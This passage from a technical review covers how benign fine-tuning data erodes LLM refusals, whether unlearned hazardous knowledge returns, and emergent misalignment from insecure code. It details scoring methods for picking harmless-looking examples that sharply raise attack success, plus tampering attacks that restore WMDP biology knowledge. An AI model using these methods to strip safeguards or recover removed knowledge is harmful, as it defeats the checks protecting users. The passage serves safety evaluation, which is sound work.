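FRAG's correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 excluding the researchers' own method, which is far stronger than the correlation for distance. It held even when the relearning data included forgotten material, where the argument about inactive inputs is weaker.

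The score is much less useful for checkpoints produced by ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the unlearning methods set selected weights to zero, and FRAG mostly separates these from methods that change nearly all the weights slightly, as the researchers acknowledge. Among the four methods that change nearly all the weights, the average scores for the 1-billion-parameter model were tiny and ranked the methods in exactly the wrong order. RMU had the highest score, which should have meant the least recovery, but it recovered the most. Ordinary fine-tuning also makes small changes to most weights, so FRAG's strong overall correlation probably doesn't apply to a suspect checkpoint produced that way.

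## Finding harmless-looking training data that erodes safety

How long a checkpoint's safety lasts also depends on what someone trains it on next. Even harmless data such as Alpaca can weaken refusals, so a content filter won't reveal the risk. Several research teams have therefore looked for a score that identifies the damaging examples before training.

### Scoring an example against anchors

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) proposed two methods that much of the later work builds on. Both compare a candidate training example with anchors, a handful of reference examples whose effect is already known. The harmful anchors are ten requests about illegal activities paired with compliant answers, and the safe anchors are the same requests paired with refusals.

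Representation matching compares activations and uses only the harmful anchors.

1. Run the model over each harmful anchor a, including its answer, and record the final hidden state at the last token, h(a).
2. Do the same for each candidate z to get h(z).
3. Calculate the cosine similarity, h(z)·h(a) / (‖h(z)‖ ‖h(a)‖), and select the candidates most similar to each anchor.

Gradient matching uses both sets of anchors.

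1. For every anchor and candidate, calculate the gradient of the loss on the first ten tokens of the answer, and rescale it to length 1.
2. Average the gradients of the harmful anchors to get g_harm, and those of the safe anchors to get g_safe.
3. Score each candidate as g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe.

The second method uses the dot-product approximation from the two-weight example, so training on a high-scoring z should make compliance more likely relative to refusal.

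To see why the safe anchors matter, suppose gradients have only two components. The first reflects what both sets of anchors share, such as their topic, and the second reflects compliance. Let g_harm = (0.8, 0.6) and g_safe = (0.8, −0.6).

| Candidate | g(z) | g(z)·g_harm | g(z)·g_safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

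A would rank first if only similarity to the harmful anchors counted, even though training on it would help refusals as much as compliance. Subtracting the similarity to the safe anchors cancels the shared component and puts B first.

The same thing happened in practice. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by similarity to the harmful gradients alone, the 100 lowest-scoring examples did slightly more damage than the 100 highest (an ASR of 53.1% against 46.6%). When they included the safe anchors, the ASR was 3.8% for the lowest-scoring examples and 66.5% for the highest.

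### What a hundred harmless examples did in 2024

He and colleagues removed openly harmful examples from Alpaca and from Dolly, another public instruction dataset, then selected 100 examples from each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each selection and tested it on the 520 AdvBench requests. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the ASR is the share that scored 5. This score appears as "GPT-3.5 ASR" in the paper's conclusion, but GPT-3.5 was only the judge. The model's ASR was 0% before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over five runs.

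| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation matching | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradient matching | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the harmless Alpaca examples did about as much damage.

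Many of the selected examples were lists or arithmetic. Of the 100 that gradient matching chose from Alpaca, 45 asked for a list, such as five exercises to improve concentration. To test whether the format matters, the researchers rewrote only the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, which raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suspect that an answer starting with "1." trains the model to open with something other than a refusal. This would fit the account that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens.

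Format doesn't explain everything, though. The examples chosen by representation matching gave 71.0%, and the top-ranked ones were all lists. A random set of Alpaca's list examples gave only 39.4%.

The selected examples also weakened the safety of models that were not used to select them. The set chosen by representation matching with Llama-2-7B-Chat gave 57.0% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 25.9% for random examples, and 49.3% on Gemma 7B, compared with 34.2% for random examples.

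Representation matching failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the 100 examples most similar to the harmful anchors gave an ASR of 18.3%, while training on the 100 least similar gave 47.3%. Gradient matching ranked the examples correctly, with an ASR of 53.4% for the most similar and 19.4% for the least similar. The model's mathematics scores were about the same after training on either set. Gradient matching looks more reliable on these results, but it did less well in later tests.

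### Retests on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, kept the idea of comparing activations but chose the layer more carefully. They make each layer's weights slightly larger and then slightly smaller, and count how often the model refuses prompts from a set of harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals. The layer with the biggest effect on refusals supplies the activations. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 this was layer 13, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was layer 18. The score now uses both sets of anchors:

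score(z) = cos(r(z), r_unsafe) − cos(r(z), r_safe),

where r(z) is the example's activation at its last token, and r_unsafe and r_safe are the averages for the harmful and safe anchors.

They fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, and did the same for gradient matching. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

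| Model | Before | 1,000 random examples | Gradient matching | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 18.5% | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 24.5% | 31.0% |

On Llama 3.1, the examples that gradient matching marked as dangerous did less damage than random ones. Two other sets of test prompts gave the same result. It's hard to see why the method works on Llama 3 but fails on such a similar model, and the paper doesn't explain it.

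Picking out the worst examples is easier than protecting a model by removing them. When Li and colleagues used their score to filter programming, medical and mathematics datasets, the ASR of the two Llama models was at most 6 points lower than with the random baseline, and in four of the six comparisons the difference was less than one point. A score can find a damaging subset even when the rest of the data causes most of the damage, as the least aligned Alpaca examples did in *When Safety Routing Breaks*.

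Filtering looks more effective in Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*. Their method replaces the average activation with a subspace, meaning a small set of directions that together capture most of the anchors' activations. For an activation h and a matrix U whose columns are those directions, the alignment is

φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²,

which is 1 if h lies entirely within the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The score is the alignment with the unsafe subspace minus the alignment with the safe one, averaged over three chat models. None of the three is the model that someone will later fine-tune.

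The next table gives HarmBench results for two models from 2025 after fine-tuning on Alpaca with the highest-scoring examples removed.

| Model | Nothing removed | Random removal | Gradient matching | Li and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.0% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 26.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1% | 29.3% | 18.2% | 19.8% | 11.5% |

The layer-wise filter also works on newer models, and here gradient matching also beats random removal. But each team's method came first in its own comparison, and the older methods' results vary a lot between papers. I trust the finding that some benign examples do far more damage than others more than any ranking of the filters.

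### Tracing broad misalignment to insecure code

Training a model to write code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* used this effect to test gradient attribution, which tries to trace a behaviour back to the training examples responsible. The test is hard because the code and the harmful answers have almost nothing in common on the surface.

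The researchers took two models that had already become misaligned in this way, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept the clearly harmful answers as anchors. They then took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure programming examples and scored each example by how similar its gradient was, on average, to the gradients of the anchors.

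The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral.

The paper doesn't explain why the models differ so much, but another of its experiments narrows down the possibilities. The AUC was still 0.832 with Mistral's gradients and Qwen's harmful answers, but it fell to 0.247, worse than guessing, with Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers. So Qwen's harmful answers work well as anchors, and the weakness is in its gradients. The two models differ in size, training and specialisation, and one misaligned checkpoint from each family isn't enough to tell which of these is responsible.

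In the same paper, the researchers also tried the method as a filter on Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the fifth of the examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. To reduce computation, they compressed the gradients and computed them only for the last four blocks of a small Qwen model. Scoring the whole collection took about an hour on eight GPUs.

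They then trained several models on the remaining data and attacked them with an automated jailbreak. For Qwen3-1.7B, the attack succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% without filtering, 52.0% after random removal and 46.3% with the gradient method of He and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter lowered the rate from 11.7% to 7.0%. These gains are useful, but the attack still succeeded more than half as often as it did without filtering on both models.

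### The choice of anchors

Changing the anchors can change the result as much as changing the method. When He and colleagues used ten hateful requests as anchors instead of ten about illegal activities, the ASR from the top 100 Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%. The kind of example selected also changed, and 32 of the 100 were now mathematics or unit conversion. In another test, using five harmful anchors instead of ten lowered the ASR from 54.8% to 17.1%.

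Without safe anchors, a filter can remove examples that teach safe behaviour. The Tulu 3 filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two parts of the collection that include training in how to handle harmful requests, compared with 20% of the collection overall. One of the removed examples was a one-line refusal, which shares a topic with the unsafe answers, like candidate A in the two-component case. The filter still helped on balance, but when the researchers removed 40% of the data instead of 20%, Llama 3.2 1B did no better than with no filtering. The loss of refusals may be part of the reason.

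The wording of the request also affects the gradient. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) paired the same insecure code with two kinds of request, with and without an explanation that the code was for teaching or research. Earlier work had found that only the version without the explanation causes broad misalignment. In the Qwen programming model, before any training on insecure code, gradients from the two versions were often perpendicular or opposed. Scoring answers without their prompts would miss this difference.

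"Opposed" may be too strong, though, because Giordani subtracted the mean from the gradients before comparing them. If that mean was taken over both versions, then whenever gradients within each version are similar, the subtraction makes gradients from different versions tend to point in opposite directions. The original gradients could all have pointed in roughly the same direction.

### Length and format

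Short answers tend to have large gradients for reasons unrelated to safety. The loss is normally averaged over the answer's tokens, and when their gradients point in different directions, more of them cancel out in a longer answer. He et al. found that unscaled gradients favoured short examples, so they rescale each gradient to norm 1.

Bach and colleagues deliberately select data by gradient size. Their filter, which needs no anchors, keeps the 20% of the data whose gradients are closest to the median size, on the theory that the largest gradients do the most damage. They fine-tuned models on four benign datasets in turn and averaged the ASR across the stages. For Qwen3-4B, it was 6.0% with the filter, 11.8% with a random selection and 16.6% with all the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 18.3%, 31.9% and 44.2%, although the ASR varied so much between stages that the averages are only a rough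 guide.

It's unclear how much of this is due to answer length. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients and 201.7 in the group with the smallest. If the tokens' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the size of their average would shrink with the square root of the length, so length alone would make the first group's gradients about √(201.7/11.5) = 4.2 times larger. They were 12 times larger. Length could therefore account for a good part of the gap, and a filter that dropped the shortest answers might have some of the same effect, but Bach and colleagues don't report that comparison.

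Other teams find a different pattern. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, a separate method that happens to share its name with the three-model filter, score each example by how far it shifts activations along a compliance direction:

v = (average activation for harmful answers) − (average activation for refusals to the same requests).

They report that the riskiest examples are open-ended questions with longer answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, the removed examples were at least 20% shorter in six of the eleven main parts of Tulu 3, about the same length in three or so, and noticeably longer in one. These methods probably respond to length in different ways, so answer length is a poor guide to which data is dangerous. A selection with the same mix of lengths and formats would be a fairer control than a random one.

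### Gradients change once training starts

A score calculated before training describes only the first training step, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also depended on batch size, with the top GSM8K examples doing much less damage at a batch size of 50 than at 10 or 20. The theory from Springer and colleagues is another reason for caution, because later training steps can affect refusals even when the first gradient does not.

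The clearest warning comes from Mistral, where gradients from the model before it was trained on insecure code gave an AUC of 0.431, so the score ranked the secure examples as slightly more dangerous. Screening the data in advance would therefore have tended to keep the insecure examples. The score identified them only when it used gradients from the trained model, too late to prevent the damage. *Follow the Gradient* suggests that the route from insecure code to general harm is unusually indirect, which may be why its Tulu 3 filter worked without this problem.

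One answer is to recalculate the scores as training proceeds. Bach and colleagues use the current model's gradients to select examples from each batch, which takes about 51% more computation. A customer might accept that, but an evaluator probably wouldn't, because anyone who is already training the model can test its refusals directly.

### From scoring data to comparing checkpoints

All these methods hold the model fixed and compare examples. An evaluator can instead compare two checkpoints by holding the data fixed.

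1. Choose perhaps 1,000 benign examples, along with harmful and safe anchors, and use the same prompts, chat format and layers throughout.
2. Score every example under the reference model and under the suspect, giving s_R(z) and s_S(z).
3. Look at the average shift, s_S(z) − s_R(z), and at whether the two models rank the examples in the same order.
4. Repeat with other anchors, and with a control fine-tune of the reference, to see how large a shift ordinary fine-tuning produces.

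A general upward shift would suggest that harmless training pushes the suspect towards compliance more than it pushes the reference. A change in the ranking would suggest that different datasets are dangerous for the two models. The refusals used as safe anchors shouldn't come from only one of the checkpoints, because a model has unusually low loss on its own wording.

Nobody appears to have validated this use. The nearest evidence is the before-and-after comparison in *Follow the Gradient*, where the AUC rose by 0.05 under Qwen and 0.43 under Mistral after training on insecure code. This shows that scores can shift between a model and its fine-tuned version. But the later checkpoints already gave harmful answers, so an ordinary safety test would have distinguished them from the earlier ones. The size of the shift also seems a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because both models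 had become misaligned, yet one shift was about eight times the other.

The test will probably also miss some hidden differences. Representation scores depend only on activations, so they would be identical for the original and rescaled versions of BERT-Tiny, even though the rescaled version recovered far faster.

Rescaled gradients have a similar limitation. In the two-weight example, the gradient that pushes the output towards 0 is (1, 1) for the first model and (0.1, 10) for the second. If a training example and a harmful anchor both have this gradient, their cosine similarity is 1 in either model, but their unscaled dot product is 2 in the first and 100.01 in the second. Rescaling is sensible for ranking examples within one model, where it keeps short answers from dominating. But in comparisons between models, it removes the difference in gradient size that made the second model fragile.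 An evaluator should therefore also calculate the unscaled dot products, preferably using the update that the intended optimiser would make.

A score that filters data well may be less useful for detecting hidden changes in a model. Wu and colleagues want a score that stays valid whichever model someone fine-tunes, and their results suggest that much of the risk comes from the data. But a score that depends less on the model can also reveal less about a difference between two models.

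The scores are better supported as a way to choose data for a trial fine-tune. In 2024, damaging examples selected with one model also eroded the safety of others, so a high-scoring benign subset should expose a weakness sooner than a random one. The evaluator could score a public dataset under both checkpoints, combine the highest-scoring examples from each so that neither model determines the choice alone, and fine-tune both on the result. Fine-tuning both on a random subset of the same size would show what ordinary customers are likely to experience. The fine-tuning would measure the difference in fragility, so the scores would only be needed to choose useful test data.

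## Testing whether unlearned knowledge comes back

The choice of fine-tuning data affects how soon refusals fail, and it can also invalidate a test of unlearned knowledge. A model trained on the facts it was meant to forget will probably answer questions about them afterwards, but this doesn't show whether it had kept the facts all along or learned them again from the training.

How fast the facts return is only partial evidence of whether the model still had them. Recovery within 20 steps suggests it did, but the evaluator would need to know how long a model with no trace of the facts takes to learn them. Recovery speed also depends on things unrelated to knowledge, such as the scale of the weights.

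### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, get around the problem by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups. They train the unlearned model on one group, T, and test it on the other, V. The facts must be impossible to work out from one another. For example, knowing the year the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help to date an unrelated event. Any knowledge of V that the model shows after training must then have already been in its weights. If unlearning only suppressed a certain kind of answer, training on T should lift the suppression and bring back the answers to V too.

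They also define removal exactly. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, or how much the weights reveal about the answer. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would then be the same apart from chance variation in training. As with refusals, a test can show that removal failed but can't prove that it succeeded.

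The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pre-training: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP, with overlapping questions removed. Each set had five groups of 157 questions. After applying unlearning with plain text, the researchers retrained the model on multiple-choice questions from four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. They tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on other text; RMU, which disrupts activations on the forget set; and training on wrong answers.

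Their measure is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T).

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower that accuracy to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the knowledge of dates.

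The 88% is somewhat higher than the share of knowledge that returned, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70%, which is 45 points above guessing. A recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores 61.6%, which is 36.6 points above guessing, or 81% of the original's margin. A model with none of the knowledge left would still score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%.

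The test might fail to detect knowledge if unlearning hid each fact separately. To check, Deeb and Roger taught a model made-up birthdays in its earlier layers, then used the later layers to hide some of them while preserving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They accept that a method which hid every fact in a different part of the network might still pass. The test also can't cover skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

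Results were quite different for birthdays that the researchers had taught by ordinary fine-tuning. For gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give, but it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. They tested only one such dataset, but many unlearning benchmarks use facts added this way, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

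### Recovery without the forgotten facts

Forgotten knowledge can also return after training on data that doesn't contain it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then retrained them on equal amounts of the forget set, related retained data or unrelated data. All three improved performance, but the forget set restored it fastest and with the fewest examples.

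Xu and colleagues classify the results by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if relearning brings performance on the forget set almost back to its original level, and catastrophic if unlearning also badly damages performance on retained material. The aim of unlearning is irreversible forgetting without that damage, and they found only one case that seemed to qualify.

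A single round of unlearning usually caused little damage but was reversible. For two of the methods, one pass of training on the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. Because this pass used the same data as the test, the model may have either recovered hidden knowledge or learned it again. Repeated rounds of unlearning could make performance collapse on everything, and relearning reversed the collapse in only some of these models.

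Recovery after training on unrelated data is better evidence that some of the knowledge survived unlearning, because that training couldn't have taught the forgotten material. But when general performance has collapsed, some of the recovery may just be the model regaining general ability. The forget sets included research abstracts and computer code, and a capable model can predict much of that text without having seen it.

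Methods that change the weights little or not at all are a poor substitute for this test because they can miss knowledge that fine-tuning would bring back. Jailbreaks, rounding the weights and putting five forgotten examples in the prompt all failed to restore the collapsed models that relearning could restore.

### How well one attack predicts another

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to make 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested them against eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the input. The other six tampered with the model's weights or activations, and four of those changed the weights by fine-tuning or pruning. The table gives some of the best checkpoints' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and a score from 0 to 1 for the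 quality of their ordinary long answers.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

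Input attacks could wrongly rank methods by their resistance to tampering. Representation rerouting, which redirects activations on harmful text, looked more secure than RMU under input attacks but did worse under tampering. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples recovered over 30 points for every method that had kept the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered over 25 points.

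Some of the fine-tuning data came from the forget set, so it could have taught the model some answers. That seems unlikely to explain such a large gain from one step, but running the same fine-tuning on a model that had never learned the material would have shown whether it did.

Che and colleagues examined how much the attacks had in common using principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that account for most of the variation in a set of scores. Three scales accounted for 89% of the variation in how much knowledge the eleven attacks recovered, so the attacks overlap a lot, but no single number describes a model's resistance to all of them. The first scale mainly separated the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology texts from the rest, and even those two often gave different results.

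Benign fine-tuning and pruning, which sets some weights to zero, gave results more like those of simple input attacks, so neither reliably predicts what relearning on related material would do. Fine-tuning on biology is more useful as a cautious estimate of what other attacks could achieve. The stronger of the two biology attacks matched or beat the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It did the same on 60 models against a separate set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute.

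All 65 models behind these figures came from one original model, and most were successive checkpoints from the same eight training runs. The evidence is therefore closer to eight independent cases than to 65.

### A relearning test with numbers

Tang and Khanna (2026) report a short test in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. They used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors that researchers first teach to a model by fine-tuning. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn 400 of the questions, then retrained it on 40 of those for 64 steps. With an unlearning method called SimNPO, the probability of the forgotten answers rose 53% of the way back to its original level within 32 steps of retraining.

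They summarise the whole run as a normalised area under the recovery curve. One way to calculate such a score is to rescale each point by the model's headroom, which is how much probability it has to regain:

R(t) = [p(t) − p(0)] / [p* − p(0)],

where p(t) is the average probability of the forgotten answers after t steps and p* is the probability before unlearning. The score is the average of R(t) over the run. It is 0 if nothing returns and close to 1 if everything returns almost at once.

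Take two made-up models with p* = 0.90.

| Training step | 0 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Model A, rescaled | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Model B, probability | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Model B, rescaled | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives scores of 0.42 for A and 0.53 for B. A's probability rose by 0.52 and B's by only 0.32, but B's rise was 80% of the 0.40 it had lost.

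The evaluator should also report the starting probability, because B had forgotten much less than A in the first place. The same problem arises with real models. In Tang and Khanna's relearning test, NPO had a recovery score of 0.068, compared with 0.383 for gradient difference. But in their main experiments on the same model, NPO had left the answers it was meant to remove with an average probability of 0.36, while gradient difference had reduced it to 0.03. NPO's low score therefore doesn't mean that it removed more. The score is also unreliable when the headroom is very small. If the headroom is 0.04, a chance rise of 0.02 counts as recovering half of it.

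For two checkpoints that both fail the forgotten questions today, a reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Collect 400 questions that the model could answer before unlearning. Choose 40 for training, and keep all questions about the same person or topic on the same side of the split.
2. Fine-tune both checkpoints on the same 40 questions for 64 steps. Test them on the other 360 after 0, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Including the 40 in the test would let memorisation raise the score.
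3. Calculate each checkpoint's recovery score from its own starting probability.
4. Repeat with different seeds and different choices of the 40 questions.
5. If neither checkpoint recovers, train for longer on more of the questions and try several step sizes.

The last step is safe only if the facts are independent, because then more training on T can't teach the model the answers to V. This is why Deeb and Roger could train on four-fifths of their facts.

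### What to compare the result with

Training a model that never learned the facts on T, then testing it on V, shows whether T reveals the answers to V. When Deeb and Roger trained such a model on some of their invented birthdays, its best accuracy on the others was 31.2%, six points above guessing. The difference could be due to chance, because they took the highest result and each test group had only 157 questions.

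This control is easy to run with invented facts, because any model that wasn't trained on them can serve as the control. For facts from pre-training, the original model can already give the answers, and a suitable substitute may not exist. Invented facts are therefore easier to test properly, but they may make unlearning look more durable than it is. An evaluator with enough resources should use both kinds.

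An unlearned model's relearning speed needs to be compared with that of a model retrained in the same way but without the forget set. Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made this comparison for image-generating models in *UNO*. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the unlearned model learned the forgotten images more slowly than the retrained one, and they conclude that unlearning had worked. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the unlearned model learned the forgotten images faster, so some of the information must have survived.

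The CelebA result is the more convincing of the two. A model that relearns more slowly than one that never saw the data hasn't necessarily forgotten more, because something else may be slowing its training. Retraining a large language model without the data as a control usually costs too much, but the filtered Deep Ignorance model is close to such a control.

General ability needs a separate check. TAR was the only method in Che and colleagues' comparison that mostly withstood fine-tuning, with one of nine fine-tuning attacks recovering more than 10 points. But the TAR model's answer quality had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, so its resistance is weak evidence that a useful model could withstand fine-tuning too.

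A model can also answer well but have become bad at learning anything new. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Not All Change Is Damage* by fine-tuning unlearned models on new tasks, including news classification. With one defence, the model scored 9.7 on forgotten TOFU questions after retraining, compared with 45.4 without the defence. However, the defended model reached 74.4% accuracy on news after fine-tuning, compared with 82.0% for the undefended one. The unlearning may therefore have seemed more durable partly because the defended model was worse at learning in general.

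### Where methods from 2026 resist relearning

Li and colleagues designed update-matched unlearning (UMU) to avoid that side effect. During training, they simulate a relearning attack and apply the same weight changes to the defended model and an undefended reference. They then train the defended model to keep the forgotten answers suppressed while matching the updated reference on retained data. Ordinary learning changes both models, so the training doesn't penalise it.

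UMU can be added to existing unlearning methods. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on TOFU, where the score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response. The model scored 92.2 before unlearning. The forget set had 40 questions, so retraining on 10% of it uses about four examples.

| Base method | After unlearning | Retrained on 10% | With UMU, retrained on 10% | With UMU, retrained on 30% |
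|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.0 | 44.8 | 24.6 | 30.5 |
| RMU | 14.6 | 89.1 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 16.1 |

UMU helped a lot, but even with it, more than half of the score returned for RMU after about four examples. Without UMU, RMU's score recovered almost completely, which also fits Deeb and Roger's finding that RMU hid inserted facts without removing them. Models with UMU learned all four new tasks better than models without it. Li and colleagues used news classification to choose which checkpoints to release, so the gains on the other three tasks are stronger evidence.

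They also tested facts about real people that the models had learned in pre-training. For Llama-3.2-3B with gradient difference, accuracy after retraining on 10% of the forgotten facts was 48.1% without UMU and 11.1% with it. Accuracy after unlearning, before any retraining, was exactly 0% in both cases, which is odd for multiple-choice questions because guessing would get some right. Either the models had stopped giving usable answers, or they were avoiding the correct ones, which would require some information about what those were. Fine-tuning the undefended model on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions raised its accuracy to 33.3%, but part of that rise could be a return to guessing.

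Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) use a longer attack in *RepSelect*. Their unlearning method filters out the main directions in the weight gradients before changing the weights, because ordinary text also depends on those directions and relearning mostly uses them. They then retrained the models for ten epochs on forgotten material that didn't overlap with the test questions, and recorded the worst result. The average probability Llama-3.1-8B gave each token of the hazardous biology answers rose only from 0.017 to 0.033.

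RepSelect did less well at removing harmful tendencies. The probability of answers encouraging cruelty to animals rose from 0.128 to 0.178 in the same Llama model and from 0.090 to 0.183 in Qwen3.5-9B. Sondej and colleagues point out that even a 13% reduction for each token would leave a 50-token answer with only 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). That assumes an equal reduction at every token, and a model could still produce a harmful answer in different words.

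Sondej and colleagues report that, compared with the original model, RepSelect lowered the probability after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods. The size of this advantage depends partly on a strict limit on side effects. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on ordinary text had moved by a KL divergence of 0.01, and two of the leading older methods had unlearned very little hazardous biology by then. The researchers also tuned every method to do well after this same attack, so an attacker with different settings might recover more.

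Their tuning experiments give another reason to test durability directly. Longer unlearning made the forgotten answers even less likely before the attack, but left the models less resistant to relearning. Choosing the checkpoint that seems to have forgotten the most can therefore make the knowledge easier to bring back.

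## Predicting relearning from knowledge left in the representations

A relearning test needs several training runs, data about the forgotten subject and preferably a control model that never learned it. Reading a model's activations takes only forward passes. If the activations showed how much knowledge remained after unlearning, an evaluator could predict relearning without training the model.

The usual way to read them is with a probe, like those that detected harmful answers during safety training. Suppose a model has unlearned some facts about fictional authors. The evaluator runs it on questions about those authors and on other questions, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe calculates

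p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the activation and training sets only w and b. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe also works on questions left out of its training, the activations must contain information about which group a question belongs to, even if the model's answers don't.

### Information that two models share

A probe on the unlearned model alone can't show how much unlearning removed, so Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare it with the original model. Let Y be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't, and let B and U be the original and unlearned models' activations on that text. What B reveals about Y has two parts:

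I(Y; B) = unique information + redundant information,

where I is the mutual information in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Unique information is available only from the original model's activations, so unlearning has removed it. Redundant information is available from either model's activations, and Goel and colleagues call it residual knowledge.

To estimate the redundant part, they train one linear probe on each model's final-layer activations and push the two probes to give the same probability for every text. Training minimises

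½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + β·D,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the probes' average losses, D is the average difference between their probabilities, and a large β forces them to agree. Residual knowledge is then H(Y) − ½(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the activations.

For example, suppose half the texts belong to the forget set, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The original model's activations show whether each text belongs to it, but the unlearned model's activations show this for only half the texts and carry no information about the rest. On the rest, the second probe can only answer 50%, and the first probe has to give the same answer, although it could do better alone. Both probes then lose one bit on half the texts and nothing on the other half, an average of 0.5 bits. The residual knowledge is 0.5 bits, and the other 0.5 bits are unique to the original model.

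The estimate is a lower bound because a better classifier might extract more. A linear probe on the final layer misses knowledge that only a non-linear probe could read or that is present only in earlier layers. Goel and colleagues consider this acceptable for an audit, since a high score is enough to fail a model. A low score is harder to interpret, because it could mean that little knowledge is left or that the probe is weak. The bound also requires strict agreement between the probes. If β is too small, their predictions can differ slightly and both probes can do better than the definition allows, which raises the estimate.

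### What the audit found on TOFU

Goel and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about TOFU's fictional authors. Forget quality measures how closely the model's outputs match those of a model retrained without the forget set. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | Retrained |
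|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
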